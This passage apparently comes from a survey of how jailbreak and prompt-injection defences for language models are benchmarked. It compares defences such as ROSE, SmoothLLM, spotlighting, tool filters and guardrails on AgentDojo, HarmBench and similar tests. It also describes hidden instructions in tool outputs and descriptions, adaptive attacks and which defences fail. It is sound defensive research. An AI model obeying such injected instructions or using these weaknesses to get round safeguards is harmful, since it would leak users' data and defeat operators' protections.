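ROSE, which subtracts the scores a model produces under a reverse prompt, can also weaken refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROSE cut GCG's success from 58% to 14% in Si and colleagues' test, but refusals of direct HarmBench requests fell from 90.5% to 83%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they fell from 88% to 70%. Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are hard to elicit from Llama 3 models, which would leave ROSE with little to subtract. That would explain why ROSE didn't increase refusals better than it explains why they fell. The figures also come from phrase matching, which may have missed some refusals that were worded differently.

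### Truthfulness and bias

A safety defence can change answers to questions unrelated to safety. Si and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and bias with BBQ, which asks about people from different social groups where a stereotype might suggest the wrong answer. On all four models, ROSE raised TruthfulQA accuracy (from 0.31 to 0.45 on Llama-3.1-8B, for example) but lowered BBQ accuracy, while SAGE lowered both. Goal prioritization, one of the strongest defences against attacks, lowered Mistral's BBQ accuracy from 0.87 to 0.47.

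Si and colleagues read the lower BBQ scores as increased bias. They may be right, but they used the same question template for BBQ and MMLU, and goal prioritization cut Mistral's accuracy on both. If the safety instructions interfere with how the model gives its answer, accuracy will fall even if the model is no more biased. One check would be to count separately the wrong answers that follow the stereotype and those that go against it. More bias should mainly increase the first group, while a formatting problem should increase both.

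### Combining defences

Different defences fail in different ways, so combining them is an obvious idea, and the gain can be much larger than the sum of their separate gains. On the smaller LLaVA, the reminder alone raised refusals of harmful requests from 6% to 12% on the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, and asking for the user's intention raised them to 7%. Using both raised them to 36%, and the model still answered 97% of harmless requests. On MOSSBench, whose harmless requests look more suspicious, the same pair raised refusals of harmful requests from 14% to 51%, but the model answered only 86% of harmless requests, down from 97%.

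Si and colleagues built eight combinations on Llama-2-7B, each with one input, one internal and one output method. None improved all three of safety, truthfulness and bias. The table shows the three combinations that did best overall. "SEA" is the truthfulness version of spectral editing, DoLa contrasts the predictions of different layers, and intention analysis has the model state the user's intention before it answers.

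| Combination | ASR under GCG | XSTest refusals | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 40% | 0.315 | 0.461 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 prompt, SEA, ROSE | 23.5% | 37% | 0.362 | 0.420 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 prompt, SEA, DoLa | 25.0% | 83% | 0.337 | 0.429 | 6.2 |
| Intention analysis, SEA, ROSE | 2.0% | 81% | 0.414 | 0.358 | 6.3 |

The combination with DoLa more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts, so it's hard to agree with Si and colleagues that it is the best overall if over-refusal matters. Replacing DoLa with ROSE gave a slightly lower ASR, better truthfulness and fewer false refusals than the undefended model, but lowered the MT-Bench score by a further 0.3. The Llama 2 prompt alone had raised false refusals to 91%, so the other two methods seem to have cancelled that effect, at least when refusals are counted by phrase matching.

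The failure to improve all three qualities is weaker evidence that they conflict than it sounds, because undefended Llama 2 could gain only 1.5 points on safety. The combinations that raised the BBQ score all used the bias version of spectral editing. They raised it by at most 1.4 points and lowered the MT-Bench score to below 2. Using a model with more room to improve would be a fairer test of whether the three aims conflict.

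### Time, tokens and memory

Published running times differ even more than published gains. Mai and colleagues report that SmoothLLM adds 0.83 seconds on average, whereas Hong and colleagues record 104.4 seconds per run, about 126 times as long. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an added delay and the second is the length of a whole run, measured on different hardware and with different models.

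How the software schedules the work can alone explain a large gap in waiting time. On hardware with spare capacity, SmoothLLM's ten copies can run side by side, and the user waits little longer than for one. If they run in sequence, the wait is about ten times as long. Both take the same amount of computation, so an operator who pays by the token will pay for ten answers even if users notice no delay.

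Hong and colleagues' other times also don't clearly show how long each method itself takes. Their output filter takes 9.1 seconds per run, although it only searches the answer for phrases, and their perplexity filter takes 1.2 seconds, although it generates five candidate answers. Most of the time must come from the models and the surrounding software. The output filter ran on hosted and open models, while the perplexity filter ran only on open ones.

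Si and colleagues avoided some of these problems by timing all their methods with MT-Bench prompts on the same type of graphics processor. Their results for Llama-2-7B show why output length matters too. The last column is the time divided by the number of output tokens.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time per answer | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 324 | 8.6 s | 27 ms |
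| Goal prioritization | 896 | 240 | 8.2 s | 34 ms |
| Contrastive activation addition, refusal | 86 | 403 | 10.8 s | 27 ms |
| DoLa | 86 | 235 | 10.4 s | 44 ms |
| ROSE | 410 | 356 | 19.3 s | 54 ms |

With goal prioritization, the model finishes its answers 5% faster because they are a quarter shorter. Each output token takes about 27% longer, and the model processes ten times as much input text. Steering increases the total time by 25% because the answers are longer, while the time per token stays the same. DoLa's answers are shorter, which partly offsets the time its extra computation adds. ROSE takes twice as long per token, as expected, since it runs the model twice at each step.

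Refusals are short, so they also distort timings. Long and colleagues timed 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests on the smaller LLaVA. Worked examples cut the average time for harmful requests from 3.5 to 2.9 seconds but raised it for harmless ones from 3.6 to 3.8 seconds. A tester who timed only the attack prompts would conclude that the defence saves time, and would rank a defence that refuses every request as the fastest.

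Memory figures depend on when the measurement starts. Si and colleagues define a method's memory overhead as the rise in memory use between the start of generation and the peak. By this measure, the truthfulness version of spectral editing has about the same overhead as no defence, 2.5% for both. But its editing matrices are loaded before generation starts, so the measure leaves them out, and its peak is about 2.8 gigabytes higher than the bare model's. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares peak memory with and without the defence, which would show this difference.

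The same defences can also rank differently on time, tokens and memory. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Self-Reminder added 87 tokens, no memory and 1.36 seconds. Llama Guard added only 0.82 seconds, but it also added 636 tokens and, because it is a separate model, about 15 gigabytes of memory. Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, added 2,279 tokens, about 6 gigabytes and nearly 30 seconds. On these figures, an operator who needs fast responses might prefer Llama Guard to Self-Reminder, but couldn't run it on a single small graphics processor.

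To compare speed, a tester can make every method generate the same number of tokens, say 256, on the same hardware and with the same number of requests running at once. This prevents short refusals from making a defence look faster, but it also hides the added delay if a defence makes ordinary answers longer. Timing a second run on harmless prompts, with the model allowed to end its answers normally, would show how long users wait.

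## How are defences against prompt injection compared?

Most tests of prompt injection involve an agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as email or online banking. The injected text tells the agent to do something with those tools, so a tester can check for a concrete event, such as a payment to the attacker's account, instead of asking a judge whether a text is harmful. The user's own request is harmless, so the agent should ignore the injected instruction and finish the job rather than refuse.

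*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most popular benchmark of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each of its 629 test cases pairs one of 97 user tasks with an attacker's goal. After each run, ordinary program code inspects the agent's output and compares the simulated environment before and after. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as the judge, partly because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

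Some results labelled "prompt injection" are closer to jailbreak rates. For example, *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* uses a language model to judge whether the output violates safety rules.

### Three rates for one task

AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes with an injection present. Attack success rate (ASR) here means the share of cases where the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

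Suppose a user asks an agent to read the minutes of a club meeting and email Priya the date of the next one. Someone has hidden an instruction in the minutes to send the membership list to an outside address. The table shows invented results for 100 tasks like this one.

| Result | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack: Priya gets the date, the list stays private | 35 | 60 | 5 |
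| Under attack: Priya gets the date, the list leaks | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Under attack: only the list goes out | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Under attack: neither goes out | 20 | 30 | 95 |
| **Benign utility** | 70% | 68% | 6% |
| **Utility under attack** | 50% | 65% | 5% |
| **ASR** | 45% | 10% | 0% |

Defence B has the larger gain, 45 points against 35, but only because it has broken the agent, which can't leak anything if it can't send an email. This is clear from the other two rates.

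The second row causes a smaller problem. The table counts its runs towards utility under attack because Priya got her email. Debenedetti and colleagues count only runs without harmful side effects, which would lower the rate to 35% without a defence and 60% with defence A. Other testers include runs like those in the second row. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues found that an undefended GPT-4o agent had a utility under attack of 47.4% and an ASR of 56.1% on τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so some runs must have counted towards both.

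Agents that fail at both tasks are common in real tests. On AgentDojo, Command R+ had an ASR of 0.95%, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) recorded an ASR of 0% and a benign utility of 0% on command-line tasks for CaMeL, a defence that keeps the model that plans the work away from untrusted data.

Merging the rates into one score can hide this failure. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) computes such a score by adding utility under attack to 100 minus the ASR. An agent that did nothing would score 100, close to the undefended Llama-3.1-8B agent's score of about 102 on both the banking and Slack tasks.

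### The defences and their AgentDojo scores

Spotlighting marks untrusted text. In AgentDojo's version, the software puts special symbols around everything a tool returns and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. Prompt repetition, also called sandwiching, restates the user's request after each tool call, so the injected text is no longer the last instruction the model has read.

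Other defences screen or clean what the tools return. AgentDojo's detector is a trained classifier that stops the agent if it finds an injection, so it is training-free only in the broad sense that also includes Llama Guard. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer prompts a language model to rewrite each tool output without the suspicious instructions. A tool filter instead has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data, and blocks the rest.

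The table gives results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues print them.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Prompt repetition | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

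The first row's benign utility of 83.0% for undefended GPT-4o is doubtful. Debenedetti and colleagues report 69.0%, and the figures for the older defences seem to come from their runs. Spotlighting and the tool filter slightly improved the agent's utility if the baseline is 69.0%, as Debenedetti and colleagues report, but lowered it by about ten points if the baseline is 83.0%.

The undefended ASR is uncertain too, because Debenedetti and colleagues print both 47.7% and 57.7% for the same attack. The lower figure is probably correct, because choosing the best of four attack texts for each case gave 57.6%, and this attack, one of the four, can't do better than that. If so, prompt repetition lowered the ASR by about 20 points rather than 30.

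The tool filter's low ASR depends partly on how the benchmark pairs user tasks with attacks. Many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, so the filter offers no protection. The same filter would have a higher ASR on a benchmark with more such cases.

AgentDojo's standard injection addresses the model by name, so a tester who switches models has to update the name. In one comparison, the attack success rate without a defence was 45.8% with a neutral form of address and 23.7% with the wrong model's name.

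### Two critical studies

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retests several published defences. Most of them require training, but the paper's criticisms of how defences are measured apply to other defences too. Each test puts a second task, such as detecting spam, inside the text that the model is supposed to process, and the attack is scored by how accurately the model completes that task. The tests don't involve agents.

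Jia and colleagues' first complaint is that many tests use too few injected instructions. The papers that introduced StruQ and SecAlign, two fine-tuning methods, relied mainly on one instruction, to print a fixed phrase. In those papers, attacks optimised with GCG scored 0.04 out of 1 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign. With varied instructions, Jia and colleagues measured 0.80 for StruQ and 0.24 for SecAlign on a benchmark of seven language tasks, and 0.88 and 0.72 on one made from MMLU questions.

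The optimised attacks used only 50 cases on the first benchmark and 25 on the second. A score of 0.72 on the second therefore means 18 successes out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 86%. The defences still lowered the score of a handwritten attack from about 0.5 to 0.14 or less. The retest refutes the claims of near-zero attack success, but it does not show that the defences are useless.

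Jia and colleagues also criticise how researchers score detectors. Many papers report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen contaminated text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. In use, a detector also needs a cut-off, and the AUC doesn't show whether the cut-off is well chosen. Attention Tracker, which looks for the model's attention shifting away from the user's instruction, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the MMLU questions but missed 69% of the injections. PromptGuard, a trained classifier, had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks but wrongly flagged 89% of the clean texts.

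Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the agent benchmarks are too easy, mainly because the Sanitizer, a single prompt to a language model, reduced the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo and τ-bench. If a simple method already scores zero, the benchmark cannot show that another method is safer. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with prepared tool outputs, defences have little room to lower the rate, because its two types of attack succeeded only 8.3% and 3.8% of the time on undefended GPT-4o. InjecAgent also does not measure utility.

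They also found faulty success criteria. In some AgentDojo cases, the injection overwrites information the user's task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attacker. One check requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and another one fails. With no defence, correcting such problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

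The errors in Agent Security Bench (ASB) were more serious. ASB adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent will use, even if the agent didn't select them, and then counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The Sanitizer had lowered the rate by about 52 points on the original version, but no defence could lower it by more than about nine points on the corrected one.

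Bhagwatkar and colleagues say that their defence, the Sanitizer, achieves "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, although its attack success rate (ASR) on ASB was 16.3%. They consider the tests that gave their strongest results weak, so they built a harder one on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. It moves on to stronger attacks, including adaptive ones, when earlier ones fail. On this test, the Sanitizer's ASR rose from 0% to 30%. The ASR of PromptArmor, a rival that uses a language model to find and delete injections, rose from 8% to 75.5%.

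The benchmarks' creators don't seem to have published a reply. Debenedetti and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism in 2024, when they wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks". They also predicted that prompt repetition would fail against an attacker who adapted to it. These statements are a fair defence of the benchmark's design, but they don't justify papers that report only the built-in attack.

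### Do the rankings hold in newer tests?

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences on a wider range of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, and found that defences that did well on some tasks failed on others. Wang and colleagues found something similar for agents, using software that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. They applied it to AppWorld (personal-assistant tasks), VitaBench (customer service) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work), and ran the defences on DeepSeek-v4-flash against an attack that rewrites its text up to 12 times.

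The table compares their ASRs with those for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. MELON re-runs the agent's steps to detect injections.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.0% | 45.9% | 44.4% |
| Prompt repetition | 27.8% | 20.8% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| Spotlighting | 41.7% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 37.8% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 35.4% | 25.9% | 26.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 35.4% | 43.5% | 35.6% |

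PromptArmor and MELON are far ahead on AgentDojo, but both do worse than the two simple prompt defences on AppWorld. The AgentDojo figures for PromptArmor and MELON are the published ones, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce, but a reproduction error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The model, tasks and attack all differ between AgentDojo and the other three benchmarks, so the table alone can't show what caused the reversal. For PromptArmor, the harder Slack test suggests that the difference in attack is enough to explain the reversal, because the attack success rate rose to 75.5% on AgentDojo's own tasks.

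The ranking of the defences on the three newer benchmarks is less certain. Spotlighting has the lowest attack success rate of the four defences on VitaBench and the highest on Terminal-Bench. But the printed rates imply that Terminal-Bench has only 45 cases, with the attack succeeding 10 times against prompt repetition and 17 times against spotlighting. If these results are treated as separate samples, the difference has a p-value of about 0.1. On VitaBench, the attack succeeded in 21 of 85 cases against prompt repetition and 37 of 85 against PromptArmor. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.01.

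A defence's effect on usefulness also varies between benchmarks. Prompt repetition raised GPT-4o's benign utility on AgentDojo but lowered DeepSeek's by 7 to 13 points on the newer benchmarks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference for Progent, which writes rules for the tool calls a task may use. It lowered benign utility by at most seven points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, two models scored below 7% with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. AgentDyn has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, according to *StepGuard* (2026), so a defence that blocks every unplanned action also blocks legitimate work.

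Results also depend on how specific the user's request is. Ma and colleagues separated tasks that state exactly what to do from those that let outside content determine the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list". When the detector PIGuard defended GPT-4o-mini, an adaptive attack had an ASR of 17.3% on the first kind and 54.2% on the second. Open-ended requests make up about 6% of their AgentDojo cases and 20% of their AgentDyn cases, so the mix of tasks alone could change a defence's average ASR.

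Researchers also disagree about what counts as an injection. Wang and colleagues count text as an attack only if it tries to decide an outcome that its writer had no authority to decide. Under their test, a job applicant may describe their own qualifications, even falsely, but telling a recruiter's agent to hire them is an attack. Geng and colleagues include cases where the attacker's goal matches the user's task, such as getting the model to answer the user's own question wrongly. Many defences fail in these cases because the attack amounts to disinformation and the text contains no separate command to find. Including more of these cases would probably make most defences look weaker.

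The most closely matched of the newer comparisons changes only where the injected text appears. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. They tested three of AgentDojo's defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models.

| Defence | ASR, text in tool output | ASR, text in tool description | Benign utility |
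|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Prompt repetition | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Prompt repetition gained almost eight points against injections in tool outputs but nothing against injections in tool descriptions. Spotlighting marks only what tools return, so it has no obvious way to protect against a malicious description. The tool filter stopped both kinds of injection but cut benign utility by more than half, although it had slightly raised GPT-4o's benign utility on the full AgentDojo benchmark.

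There is still little evidence on how well defences protect the newest agents. Wang and colleagues found ASRs above 20% on AppWorld for GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, which leaves room for a defence to help, but they tested these three models only without one. On other models, a standard attack may succeed too rarely to show whether a defence helps. In Ma and colleagues' test, AgentDojo's built-in injection succeeded just 0.3% of the time on undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so every defence looked nearly perfect.

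## What would a fair comparison have to fix and report?

A reader who sees two published gains usually can't tell whether one defence is better or its test was easier. Four teams have proposed ways to address this. Hong and colleagues specify which settings have to match. Xu and colleagues propose a set of measures to use alongside the attack success rate (ASR), and Wang, Ji and colleagues (not the team behind *MetaPI*) propose another. Beyer and colleagues give guidelines for running and reporting tests.

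### Matching the whole configuration

Hong and colleagues write a configuration as ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩: the target model, attack, defence, prompt set and judge. If A is PAIR, the tester also has to name the helper model and say how many queries it may send. Two results are directly comparable only if both the methods and the relevant settings match, so a tester comparing two defences has to run both with the same M, A, S and J.

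Changing one model setting can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, using the same software and prompts. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Turning reasoning on only for the defended run would therefore look like a gain of almost 45 percentage points.

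Testers have to judge which differences are relevant, because no two runs match in every detail, down to the graphics card and software library versions. Hong and colleagues' test platform, PromptSecurity, saves each run's prompts, responses, verdicts, settings, query counts, calls to helper models, running times and dates, so a reader can look for mismatches that the tester thought unimportant.

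### Measuring more than attack success

Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 of them scored attacks by ASR alone. According to their comparison table, only five measured whether a defence preserves performance on ordinary tasks. Their own framework, Security Cube, scores a defence on its relative reduction in ASR, its overhead and its effect on usefulness. If U is a score on harmless tasks, the last of these is

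ΔU = U with the defence − U without it

and the same subtraction gives the extra tokens, time and memory.

Security Cube also scores the judge, partly by comparing the ASR according to people, α_h, with the ASR according to the judge, α_j:

ΔASR = |α_h − α_j|

This measure misses errors that cancel out. If a judge wrongly flags 20 harmless outputs in a set of 100 and misses 20 harmful ones, ΔASR is zero although 40 verdicts are wrong. It also doesn't show whether the judge overstates or understates the ASR, which affects the measured gain from a defence. Suppose a judge overstates the ASR by 8 points without the defence and understates it by 8 points with it. ΔASR is 8 in both runs, but the measured gain is 16 points too large. Xu and colleagues also measure agreement on individual outputs, which would reveal the errors that cancel out but not whether the remaining errors raise or lower the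 ASR.

Security Cube's definitions are inconsistent about what the judge receives. The formal definition of a successful attack gives it the original request, but the formula for ASR gives it the jailbreak prompt. This may be a notation error, but the choice between these two inputs made a very large difference in the ABJAttack experiment.

Security Cube's measure of attack stability is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues define it as the standard deviation of an attack's success rates across different harmful requests. But most of their reported values fit the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results for a single request, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate of p. This is zero whether the attack always works or always fails. A defence that cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 50% would therefore make the attack look as unstable as possible, but cutting it to zero would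 make the attack look perfectly stable. The success rates from the repeated runs would be easier to interpret.

Wang, Ji and colleagues study guardrails, which check a request, the model's internal state or its answer, and block whatever looks unsafe. They use five measures:

- ASR against the whole system, including the target model's own refusals.
- The pass rate, or share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through.
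- The extra delay, found by subtracting the response time without the guardrail.
- The extra graphics memory, found in the same way from peak use.
- The false positive rate, or share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks.

They ran nine attacks on Llama-3-8B with 13 versions of nine guardrails. To rank these, they rescaled each measure so that the best guardrail scored 1 and the worst 0:

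score = (worst − value) / (worst − best)

They then averaged the five scores. The table shows some of the results, with the combined score calculated from their rounded figures. GuardReasoner is a trained model that reasons about a text before classifying it.

| Guardrail | Mean ASR | Mean pass rate | Combined score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – |
| PromptGuard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.83 | 1 |
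| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.79 | 2 |
| Llama Guard, checking requests | 22.7% | 70.4% | 0.65 | 7 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | 0.62 | 9 |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.57 | 11 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 0.57 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, checking requests | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.51 | 13 |

### One score or several?

The guardrail with the lowest attack success rate ranked last because it was slow and used a lot of memory. It ranked below SmoothLLM, even though attacks succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail.

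By the same formula, an unprotected model would score about 0.68, ahead of seven of the 13 guardrails. It has no extra delay or memory use and no false positives, so it gets roughly full marks on three of the five measures. It also gets 0.39 for ASR, because SmoothLLM's poor result sets the bottom of the scale.

The ranking also depends on which guardrails are in the list. Without SmoothLLM, the worst mean ASR would be 23.9% instead of 30.3%, and every other guardrail's ASR score would have to be recalculated. Llama Guard, when checking answers, would fall from second place to fourth, even though its performance had not changed.

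The pass rate also means different things for different guardrails. For a guardrail that checks requests, it counts every attack prompt that gets through, including those the target model then refuses, while for one that checks answers, it counts only the harmful answers that get through. The two versions of Llama Guard have almost the same ASR, but their pass rates are 70.4% and 22.5%. That difference in pass rate accounts for most of the gap between second and seventh place.

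The argument for a single score is that people have to choose something, and few will study five columns for 13 products. Wang, Ji and colleagues publish all five measures and say that the best choice depends on the deployment. An operator could choose more directly by setting limits first. An operator with plenty of memory who can tolerate delay but wants very few harmless requests blocked could rule out the guardrails with many false positives, then take the one with the lowest ASR among the rest. That would be GuardReasoner checking answers, which is eleventh in the ranking. An operator with a small graphics processor would probably choose PromptGuard. Both can use the same table without agreeing on how many points of ASR a gigabyte of memory is worth.

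### What shared toolkits fix

Many of Beyer and colleagues' recommendations concern details that shared software could standardise, such as chat templates, number formats and the treatment of invisible tokens. The table shows how Hong and colleagues rated their own platform and five of the benchmarks they compared. "Yes" includes partial credit.

| Work | Models, attacks, defences and judges tested | Records which prompts it used | Same decoding settings for all target models | Same helper model for all attacks | Same language model behind all judges |
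|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 32, 18, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| JailbreakBench | 4, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | No (disputed) | No | No |
| PandaGuard | 49, 19, 12, 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | 3, 9, 9, 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 10, 13, 5, 7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues | 11, 20, 9, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column means little for works with a single judge. The counts are more useful for seeing what each project was for. HarmBench, from 2024, was mainly for comparing attacks and models, and Hong and colleagues report that it tested only one defence. JailbreakBench added ready-made defences and a public leaderboard the same year, and PandaGuard covered many more models, attacks and defences in 2025.

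Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, tests whole systems instead of separate defences. The testers first measure how safely a system responds without an attack, using 1,200 prompts in 12 risk categories for text systems. They then apply a standard set of jailbreaks and have the same evaluator judge both sets of responses. MLCommons calls the difference in safety the "Resilience Gap".

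Using one evaluator prevents a change of judge from creating a gap. But the Resilience Gap measures the effect of attacks on one system, not the gain from a defence. In an invented example, a system gives unsafe answers to 30% of plain requests and 35% of attacks, a gap of 5 points. A defence lowers these figures to 5% and 20%. The system is now safer in both cases, but its gap has grown to 15 points. To find the defence gain, a tester would have to run the benchmark with and without the defence and compare the results under attack.

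MLCommons applied version 0.5 to 39 systems and published the results without naming the systems, so outsiders cannot check a grade by retesting the same system. In February 2026, it released version 0.7, a method for testing single-message jailbreaks that starts from a taxonomy (MLCommons, 2026).

### Can tests rank defences?

Hong and colleagues argue that researchers should report results with their configurations and stop ranking methods as if the configuration didn't matter. Their own data support this. On the hosted models, attacks that disguise the request had an advantage of 2.3 points, but leaving out one attack, CodeChameleon, turned this into a disadvantage of 1.7 points.

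SmoothLLM's poor result in the guardrail study also comes from a single attack. ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 22.7% of the time against the unprotected model and 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM. Across the other eight attacks, SmoothLLM lowered the mean ASR slightly, from 23.8% to 23.0%.

Even careful results can be compared unfairly when defences were tested on different models. In Hong and colleagues' breakdown by attack, PrimeGuard gained 80.8 points against GPTFuzzer and the output filter gained 55.0. But PrimeGuard ran only on the open models, while the output filter also ran on hosted ones such as GPT-5.2, where GPTFuzzer had less success without a defence. If the 55.0 points include the hosted models, as seems likely, much of PrimeGuard's lead is because it had more room to improve. Against IFSJ, which was tested only on the open models for both defences, the output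 filter gained slightly more, with 72.2 points against PrimeGuard's 69.0.

Rankings can still be useful. An operator's configuration will never exactly match a published one, so a test is useful only if some of its results carry over. One way to judge whether they will is to count how often a defence helps. On the open models, PrimeGuard gained more than one point in 87% of configurations, SmoothLLM in 65% and RPO in 39%. A ranking that holds across most models and attacks is more likely to hold for a new model or attack than one based only on averages, though the newest models might still behave differently.

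### Default settings or tuned ones?

The tester also has to choose settings for each defence, and a poor choice can make a method look useless. Wang, Ji and colleagues set the perplexity filter to reject only prompts with a higher perplexity than any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench. At this setting, the filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks. A lower threshold would have caught more of GCG's odd strings and probably blocked more harmless requests. The threshold therefore partly explains why the filter showed no overall gain, although no threshold is likely to do much against attacks written in ordinary sentences.

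Running every method with its default settings stops researchers from tuning only their own defence, but the defaults can also bias the comparison. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG usually runs with a default number of search steps that makes it look very compute-intensive, though it can reach a substantial success rate with far fewer steps.

The designers could instead tune their own method, since they know it best, but one team might spend a week on it and a rival team an hour. The fixed search budget that Si and colleagues suggest would prevent this. Testers could run both the default and the tuned version on new prompts. A large difference between the two would indicate to operators that the defence needs adjusting for each model.

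### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Fixed tests are easier for another team to repeat than adaptive ones, but the two can give very different results, as they did in the guardrail study. When GuardReasoner checked requests, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 7.8% to zero for jailbreaks collected from the web and from 13% to zero for GCG. Against X-Teaming, a group of cooperating agents that adapt their approach during a conversation, the ASR was 91% without GuardReasoner and 92% with it. The best defence tested against X-Teaming, GradientCuff, still left an ASR of 64%.

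An adaptive test depends on the tester's skill, which nobody can standardise. Testers can still agree on the harmful goals, the attacker's access to the system, the budget and the definition of success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes this kind of approach, ranking the safeguards of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

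The measured cost of an attack is only an upper limit, because a better attacker might later find a cheaper method. It also reflects all of the model's safeguards together. One defence's contribution would be the difference in cost with and without it, provided the testers tried equally hard both times.

Fixed and adaptive tests measure different things, so a paper can report both separately. Researchers can use the fixed test to compare many defences with little effort, then run the adaptive test on the few that did well.

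### A record for one claim

Suppose a paper claims that its defence cuts ASR by 40 points. The next table shows the record a reader would need to compare this claim with another. All the entries are invented. The last column names the researchers who recommend each item or include it in their framework.

| Field | Entry | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | An open 8-billion-parameter model, exact version, 16-bit numbers, the developer's chat template, no system prompt | Hong, Beyer |
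| Attack | PAIR, named helper model, up to 60 queries per request, run again on the defended model | Hong, Beyer |
| Defence | A safety reminder before and after the message, full wording published | Hong |
| Preparation | Best of five wordings on 50 development requests | Beyer, in part |
| Prompts | 200 separate test requests from HarmBench, with their identifiers | Hong, Beyer |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.8, complete answers, one final answer per request | Hong, Beyer |
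| Judge | HarmBench classifier, shown the original request and the answer | Hong, Beyer |
| ASR | 62% without the defence, 22% with it | Hong, Xu |
| Relative reduction | 65% | Xu |
| Changed outputs | 90 became safe, 10 became harmful | Hong |
| Uncertainty | Gain of 40 points, 95% interval about 32 to 48 | Hong, Beyer |
| Second judge | ASR of 47% without the defence, 18% with it | Beyer |
| Human check | 50 answers from each run, results published | Beyer, Xu |
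| Harmless requests | False refusals up from 6% to 14%, instruction-following down from 71% to 69% | All four, in different forms |
| Running cost | 90 extra tokens, 0.4 seconds, no extra memory | Xu; Wang and Hong, in part |
| Evidence | Code, outputs, verdicts and dates of the runs | Hong; Beyer, in part |

The proposals cover the preparation field least well. Beyer and colleagues ask for separate development and test prompts, but a reader also needs to know how many versions of a defence the designers tried. The best result from 50 wordings is more likely than the best from five to reflect luck or a close fit with the development prompts.

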